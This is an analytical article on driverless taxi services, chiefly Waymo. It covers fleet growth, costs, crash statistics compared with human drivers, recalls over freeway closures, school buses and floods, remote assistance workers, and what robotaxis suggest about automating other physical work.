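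Limited freeway access is the main restriction on which roads the cars can use. Waymo's cars have had access for only part of 2026, and without freeways a trip across Los Angeles or Phoenix can take so long that few people would choose it. Snow is another limit. Denver is the only one of the 14 cities where heavy snow is routine, and it has had public riders only since September. The list includes no rural areas or small towns, where a taxi would have fewer customers and longer empty drives between them. This limit is more economic than technical, but it also restricts how much driving the service can take over.

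### The other companies

Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the closest to Waymo in size. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. Its reported growth of 212% in a year understates the growth in driverless rides, because the 2024 figure of about 988,000 included rides with safety staff on board. Baidu said at the time that just over 70% of those rides were fully driverless, so driverless rides had grown to about four and a half times their number a year earlier. Growth was still speeding up, with 41% more driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second.

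Pony.ai, another Chinese company, is easier to track by vehicles than by rides. Its fleet more than tripled in a year, from fewer than 300 robotaxis at the end of 2024 to 961 in November 2025. A fleet total can include cars that are still in testing, and it doesn't show how much the others are used. WeRide, also Chinese, had around 750 robotaxis in October 2025. In November 2025 it began commercial rides with nobody at the wheel in Abu Dhabi, where it had carried Uber passengers with a safety operator since December 2024. WeRide's totals combine both kinds of service, so they overstate its driverless service, and one launch isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

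Tesla is the hardest to measure. It started its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and its San Francisco Bay Area service had a person in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Tesla began running a few cars in Austin with no employee on board, among a larger number that still had one. A total for the whole service is therefore a poor guide to how many rides were driverless. The size of its service areas is also a poor guide, because a company can offer rides across a large area with only a handful of cars. Lambert puts Tesla's Houston area at about 250 square miles, five times the size of Waymo's there in September.

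Zoox, owned by Amazon, uses a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so all its public rides are driverless. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. Because the rides are free, they can show that the vehicle works but not how many people would pay to use it.

The figures for the Chinese companies are about a year old, and all three companies planned to expand in 2026. The figures still show that driverless taxis don't depend on one company's technology or one country's roads. At least two companies had each reached hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week by the end of 2025.

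### How small a share this is

Waymo provides about 1% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in the United States. Lyft, the second-largest ride-hailing company, reported 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all of them in the US, where it had about 30% of the market. That implies around 2.8 billion ride-hailing trips a year, or 53 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 to 630,000 weekly trips are 0.9% to 1.2% of that. The true share is a little lower, because this total leaves out traditional taxis and the market has grown since 2024. Including other US driverless services would make little difference unless Tesla now provides far more driverless rides than it did at the start of the year.

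Waymo's cars cover roughly one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reported in June that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 210 million a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year.

If a human driver completes two trips an hour, Waymo's 500,000 trips a week would take human drivers 250,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 6,000 people. The hours worked by Waymo's own staff, including the people who clean, charge and remotely assist the cars, offset part of that saving in labor.

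Waymo would have to grow about fiftyfold to provide half of today's ride-hailing trips. That would take a little under six years if its rides doubled every year, and almost ten if they grew by 50% a year, as they recently did in California. Even in the occupation where robots have made the most visible progress, driverless rides would therefore need to grow faster than they do now to make up half the work by the end of 2031. Competitors could supply some of that growth.

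### What a car costs, and whether anyone makes money

Waymo doesn't publish the price of its vehicles. In 2021 its then chief executive, John Krafcik, compared the cost of a car fitted with Waymo's equipment to that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which was well over $100,000. Waymo has since introduced the Ojai, a van made by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes the van as more cost-effective, without giving a price, and reports that about 300 were in service in August. That was less than a tenth of the fleet, so any savings have barely begun. In 2024 Baidu put the price of its purpose-built car, the RT6, at under $30,000.

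Even at the higher price, the car is a modest part of the cost of a ride. Four thousand vehicles making 500,000 trips a week average about 6,500 trips each a year. A $120,000 car that lasts five years therefore costs about $3.70 per trip, and a $28,000 one about 90 cents. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, which is about $17 a ride at a little over 400,000 rides a week. A cheaper car would help, but the fare also has to pay for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots, remote staff and miles driven without passengers.

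Waymo almost certainly loses money overall. Alphabet includes Waymo's results in a division called Other Bets, along with those of an internet service and several smaller businesses. Hong reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo could have broken even only if the other businesses had lost the whole $2.05 billion. Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, which it would not have needed to do if fares were paying for its growth.

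These losses include research and the cost of opening new cities, so they don't show whether a ride in an established city pays for itself. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou, which averaged 23 orders a day each, were earning enough to cover the cost of the vehicle and of running it. That calculation leaves out research, and the company as a whole was still making a loss. Waymo's cars average about 18 trips a day if its weekly total is 500,000, and American fares are much higher than Chinese ones, so its busiest cities may be close to covering their running costs. Neither Waymo nor Alphabet has published the figures needed to check this.

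## How safe driverless taxis are compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo counted the crashes its cars were in, whoever was at fault, and compared them with its estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

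| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the crash counts can be calculated. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they include the effect of chance on Waymo's record but not errors in the human rate.

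The last row depends on only three crashes. Waymo found a 92% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in its data through December 2025, and a 94% reduction in its data through March 2026. Both figures also correspond to three crashes, so the cars seem to have driven about 100 million more miles without another crash that serious. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks the severity of a crash as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

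### Which crashes the cars avoid

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
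| Following on from another crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, mainly because other drivers run into its cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from every US operator of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common.

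A driverless car that keeps its distance, obeys traffic lights and is never distracted by a phone can avoid nearly all the crashes that would be its own fault, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

### How the human benchmark works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. Until June 2025 they had to report even a light touch. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such bumps to the police, so comparing all reported crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which both sets of records cover better.

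Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the public's crashes per mile would make the fleet's crash rate look almost twice as high as the public's, even if the two were equal.

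Waymo then weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. The reduction relative to human drivers therefore ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, largely because the human rate varies.

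The last step corrects for injury crashes that people never report, which NHTSA estimates at about 32% of the total. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use the correction.

### How the studies developed

Early results depended on very few crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles through October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 2.80 for human drivers. That 85% reduction is based on three Waymo crashes, and a fourth would have made it 80%.

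By 2025 Waymo had eight times the mileage, enough to separate crashes into 11 types. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and weighted the human benchmark by location. Waymo said the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians than the benchmark, almost the same as today's figures.

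Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues then added hourly traffic data to the comparison in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Crash rates are highest between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's share of overnight miles is about four times the average driver's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Human drivers who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (78% to 100%). Driving at easier times of day therefore can't explain Waymo's low crash rate.

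Insurance claims offer a way to compare safety without relying on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims, which people make against another vehicle's insurer for damage or injury, for Waymo's vehicles and human drivers. Waymo summarises two of these studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims for Waymo's vehicles, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

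The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every crash and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

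### Objections and replies

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies. The company replies that it publishes its crash list and mileage so that anyone can repeat the calculations. Teoh and colleagues built their own benchmark and reached a similar conclusion, but they had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures without being able to verify them. Two of them had also worked with Waymo researchers earlier on a checklist for such studies.

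Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang had an AI model classify these accounts. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The way operators write these accounts may influence human readers too. This is less of a problem for data on injuries and airbags, because operators enter them in separate fields.

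The choice of benchmark matters more than who did the calculation. For San Francisco, Waymo's human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles is about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. Teoh and colleagues didn't correct for unreported crashes, and they included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it depends on more assumptions. Even in a deliberately harsh test, which compares the rate for all of Waymo's injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with the IIHS rate for human drivers across all its areas (1.49), Waymo's rate is 55% lower.

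Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. Waymo answers that the average reflects the drivers its cars share the road with, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The most relevant comparison for replacing paid work would be with professional drivers. Waymo says there is no adequate public data on them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did use Uber drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark, but Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there at the time.

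Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and safety features. The second Swiss Re study addressed this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions shrank only slightly, from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injuries.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. The empty cars don't explain why driverless cars have fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes fell by 82% too.

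Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because its cars have driven too few miles there. It plans to report freeway results separately once they have driven enough. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say that Waymo's record comes only from urban roads it had already mapped.

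A car can also cause a crash without touching anything, for example by stopping suddenly so that another driver swerves into a third vehicle. The human benchmark leaves out such crashes because police records don't count a vehicle that nobody hit, so Waymo excludes them too. The comparison would still be unfair if driverless cars caused more of these crashes per mile than people do. Operators have to report crashes that their cars allegedly contributed to, even without contact, so researchers could count the driverless ones, but they lack a matching number for human drivers.

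### Why deaths are harder to judge

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that its death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher.

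Waymo would have reached 275 million miles in early July 2026, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes by then. Teoh and colleagues found none through 2024. News reports described two in 2025, and in both another vehicle ran into a Waymo car. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports a total of three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, so at most one other crash could have been fatal, unless a case is still unresolved.

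Every fatal crash raises the mileage a fleet needs:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column gives the fairer comparison. RAND's rate counts deaths on all US roads, including freeways and rural highways, while Waymo's record counts each of its vehicles involved in a fatal crash on city streets. The IIHS data match Waymo's record more closely. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

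At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in two, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do that well by chance about 6% of the time; if they were in three, about 15% of the time. Waymo's record on deaths is encouraging, but through June 2026 it fell just short of the usual standard of proof. If the fleet had been in two fatal crashes by then and none since, it would have met that standard during the summer.

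Less direct evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo had three crashes that seriously injured people, the kind most likely to kill, where human drivers would have had 58. In an earlier study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo built the simulation, and reconstructions of past crashes can't include new kinds that driverless cars might cause.

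### Tesla, the Chinese services and other operators

Waymo's results provide little evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA like any other US operator, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo published little or none. Ten police-reportable crashes in one million miles would be more than twice the human average rate, while ten in 20 million miles would be about an eighth of it. For Tesla, analysts would also need separate mileage for cars with an employee on board, since that person can prevent a crash.

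The reports are hard to compare. Nearly all the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had something redacted, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Without that text, a reader often can't tell who hit whom or whether the damage was minor. Companies also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

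Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In Cruise's reports, Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars, and thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 22% of them. For Waymo the figure was 16%. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the percentages don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

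NHTSA's rules apply only to US roads, so its files don't cover rides in China. To compare Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide with human drivers there, researchers would need the companies' mileage and crashes by city, and Chinese records of human crashes that use the same definitions.

Other driverless systems may not be as safe as Waymo's. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system designed for Level 4 automation, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. No taxi company would be allowed to put a system with that record on the road, but the result shows that two systems at the same level of automation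 can differ greatly in safety.

### A low crash rate and rare situations

Waymo argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. The argument is convincing for common dangers, such as a car running a red light or a child stepping out from behind a van. A fleet that handled those badly would have had far more than Waymo's 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles.

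It is much less convincing for the long tail of rare situations. Suppose a situation arises once every 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars injure someone every time. It would have come up about 27 times by June 2026 and caused about 15% of Waymo's injury crashes. If engineers solved it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would rise only from 82% to 85%. A car could therefore fail every time in dozens of much rarer situations and still have an excellent crash rate.

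A driverless car can also avoid a crash by stopping and waiting for help when it can't handle a situation. If it blocks a street for twenty minutes and nobody hits it, the incident doesn't appear in its crash record.

Situations that are rare in one place can be common in another. Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so even if its cars handled icy hills badly, this would add almost nothing to its crash rate there. The cars will encounter icy hills every winter in Denver.

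## Where driverless taxis fail and how people help them

Recall filings, investigations and news stories cover some of the failures that don't show up in crash rates. They show what can go wrong but not how often. Reporters favour striking cases, and Waymo doesn't publish how many closed lanes, floods or stopped school buses its cars have handled correctly.

### Two freeway suspensions in one year

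Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. By Waymo's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in six incidents in April 2026, and the company restricted freeway driving for a time. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given priority to avoiding some other hazard. One passenger, quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), described a car that sped away from the police and wrote that he "felt utterly helpless".

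Waymo took its cars off freeways and issued a recall. Recalling a driverless fleet usually means updating its software, which doesn't require a trip to a garage. By 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had software meant to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow down near them. Waymo started returning to freeways on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of freeway rides at the end of July.

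By October, cars were entering closed lanes again.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in which cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car on Interstate 280 tries to pass highway patrol vehicles; Waymo updates its software to keep cars away from closed lanes |
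| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The highway patrol was running a traffic break on 6 November. In a traffic break, officers turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

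California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered roadworks. Its ban covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until the company shows the department that it has fixed the problem, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained drivers at the wheel. At the end of November it had no software fix for closed lanes, so the recall of all 4,488 of its cars only keeps them off freeways.

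The June software may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The cars made 13 incursions in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures they passed correctly in either period. The department could act without knowing the failure rate, because a single car travelling at speed among road workers could kill several people.

### Stopped school buses

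Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta.

Some Waymo cars stopped correctly for a school bus, then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo traced this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the cars predict what others will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and shows that Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

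Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district had documented 19 in all and wanted the cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

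The next known failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the worker wrongly answered no. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, quotes the question from the NTSB's findings. Another car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

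In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix. Some of the increase after the fix could come from a larger fleet and from schools watching more closely. Human drivers pass stopped school buses very often, so Waymo could be right that its cars do better. Still, Koopman had good grounds for writing in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

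### Floods, emergency scenes and the Cruise collision

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It applied this temporary measure to all 3,791 cars and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

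The temporary fixes for floods and closed freeway lanes both limit the places and conditions in which the taxis drive. This makes the service safer immediately, but it leaves more of the driving to people.

Driverless cars have had trouble at emergency scenes for longer. San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly in 2023 that they were blocking fire engines or driving into places where crews were working. The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, so it is too early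 to tell whether the fix has worked.

California's 2026 rules also let officials electronically order a company to have all its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars break such an order may lose its permit. Such orders should help at a large fire, but they will do little in the first minute of an emergency or when one officer steps into a junction.

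In the worst case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran into her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state said that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, so the fix was never tested in driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

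### What remote workers can do

In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a remote worker live camera images and a question, such as whether a road is closed or, as in Austin, whether a bus has its signals on. The worker can answer, suggest a lane or draw a path. The car's software then checks the suggestion and does all the steering and braking itself, unlike in teleoperation.

Signal delay limits how remote workers can help a car. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating driverless taxi companies' use of remote staff, that a signal typically took about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a worker in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the worker was abroad. A round trip abroad therefore takes about half a second, and the worker also needs time to react. That is far too slow to avoid a pedestrian but fast enough to tell a stationary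 car which lane to use. Tesla told Markey that its staff could drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

Remote workers also help after crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

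Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any one time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. In 2023, Cruise had reported one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. The comparison suggests progress, though the companies may have divided the work differently.

These figures also imply a limit on how often the cars can get help. If each worker spends 30 seconds on a request and is busy half the time, 70 workers can answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. The cars must therefore do most of their driving without advice. But a low average doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once.

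On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is the legal rule, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a queue built up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

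To see how quickly this can happen, suppose 1,000 cars each reach a new dark junction one minute after leaving the last, and ask for confirmation every time. Seventy workers who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 140 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. It drives for one of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other six. In the real outage the cars asked less often, but there were still far too few workers to help when the whole city needed them, even though they could help on an ordinary day.

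Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This fix is hard to test well in ordinary traffic, because a single broken traffic light doesn't create a queue of confirmation requests.

### How much human work each car needs

Besides assisting the cars remotely, people have to vacuum the seats, plug in the chargers, check the sensors and fetch cars that can't move. In a trial in Atlanta, Waymo paid delivery couriers to close doors that passengers had left open, because a car with an open door can't drive away.

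The hours spent on remote assistance can be estimated fairly well from the number of workers on duty. With 70 people on duty at any time, the total is 11,760 hours a week, or about four hours for each of 3,000 cars. The other rows in this table are rough assumptions, such as 20 to 60 minutes a day for cleaning, charging and parking each car.

| Work | Hours per car per week, low estimate | High estimate |
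|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 4 | 4 |
| Cleaning, charging and moving cars at the depot | 2 | 7 |
| Inspection and repair | 1 | 3 |
| Recovering stuck cars and helping passengers | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |

At these rates, one full-time worker could look after between two and five cars. If human drivers completed two trips an hour, they would need about 63 hours a week to match the rides one Waymo car provides. The support work therefore offsets 13% to 27% of the driving labour each car saves. The true share is smaller, because human taxi drivers also have to clean and refuel their cars.

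The estimate leaves out engineers, mapping crews and the specialists who supervise test drives. Their work grows mainly with the number of new cities and new problems, so it should take fewer hours per ride as the fleet grows. Cleaning hours per ride won't fall in the same way unless machines take over the cleaning.

### Temporary rules and shared faults

These failures usually happened because the car applied the wrong rule, and few came from poor control of the car. The cars in the Bay Area steered neatly between the cones, and the one in the flood had detected the water. But a lane that was open yesterday may be closed tonight, or a police officer may signal cars to stop at a green light, and a map or highway code can't settle such cases in advance.

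Hogan argues that driving is largely social behaviour, and that reading other people's intentions was always going to be the hard part for driverless taxis. He had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down because a police car was swerving in front of him with its lights on. His argument fits the police cases well, but it fits the flood poorly because that case didn't depend on reading anyone's intentions. Obeying officials can also require a vehicle to leave its approved roads. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers emergencies in which officials may have to direct a driverless truck off a freeway and onto a detour outside its normal route.

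These situations are more common than the phrase "long tail" suggests. TNW points out that American freeways have roadworks every day. But each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, so a car's software can misread one even if the car drives through closures every night.

The cases also show that one fault can affect a whole fleet. The September 2025 software release gave thousands of cars the same new fault with school buses within a few weeks. During the power cut, many cars had the same problem at once and had to wait in the same queue for human help. A company can limit the harm from faulty software by releasing it to a few cars at a time, but it can't control how many cars a power cut affects.

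The companies reply that shared software is also their greatest advantage, because one correction reaches every car. When a human driver learns to stop for a school bus, other drivers don't improve. Waymo corrected its school bus software across the fleet in 12 days, and its first freeway update took 13 days. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology.

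The reply is right that corrections spread quickly, but they also have to work. Waymo finished its update eight weeks after the first known school bus failure, and violations continued for months afterwards. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes again three days after the update of 6 November. Sending new software to 4,488 cars is now easier than working out what the software should do at the next closure, which still takes engineers months. People drive those roads in the meantime.

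## What driving predicts about other physical work

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public and six more to reach about 1% of American taxi and ride-hailing trips. Optimists and pessimists about robots both call driving a hard test case, but they mean different things by it.

Optimists think driving is harder to automate than most physical work. If they are right, Waymo's success is an encouraging sign for easier jobs, and its delays are weak evidence about how long those jobs will take. Pessimists think driving is easier than most physical work, in which case Waymo's delays suggest that other work will be delayed too.

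### Two arguments from the same history

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Driving is harder to automate than most physical work.
2. Machines can now drive without people.
3. The methods that made this possible also work for other tasks.

The pessimistic argument has three as well:

1. Driving is easier to automate than most physical work.
2. It still took 17 years to get from a serious start to about 1% of one market.
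3. The causes of the delay also affect other work, and better tools have not removed them.

The second premise is true in both arguments. The first premises contradict each other, and neither is true in general, because tasks can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Driving needs far more reliability than folding towels but far less manual skill, and rewiring a fuse box needs a lot of both.

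Much therefore depends on the third premise. If serious work on general-purpose handling robots began in 2023 and repeats driving's timetable, a service would open to the public in 2034 and reach 1% of its market in 2040. The claim that machines will do half of physical work by the end of 2031 would then be badly wrong. But developers in 2023 had learning methods that nobody had in 2009, so they may not need to repeat driving's early years.

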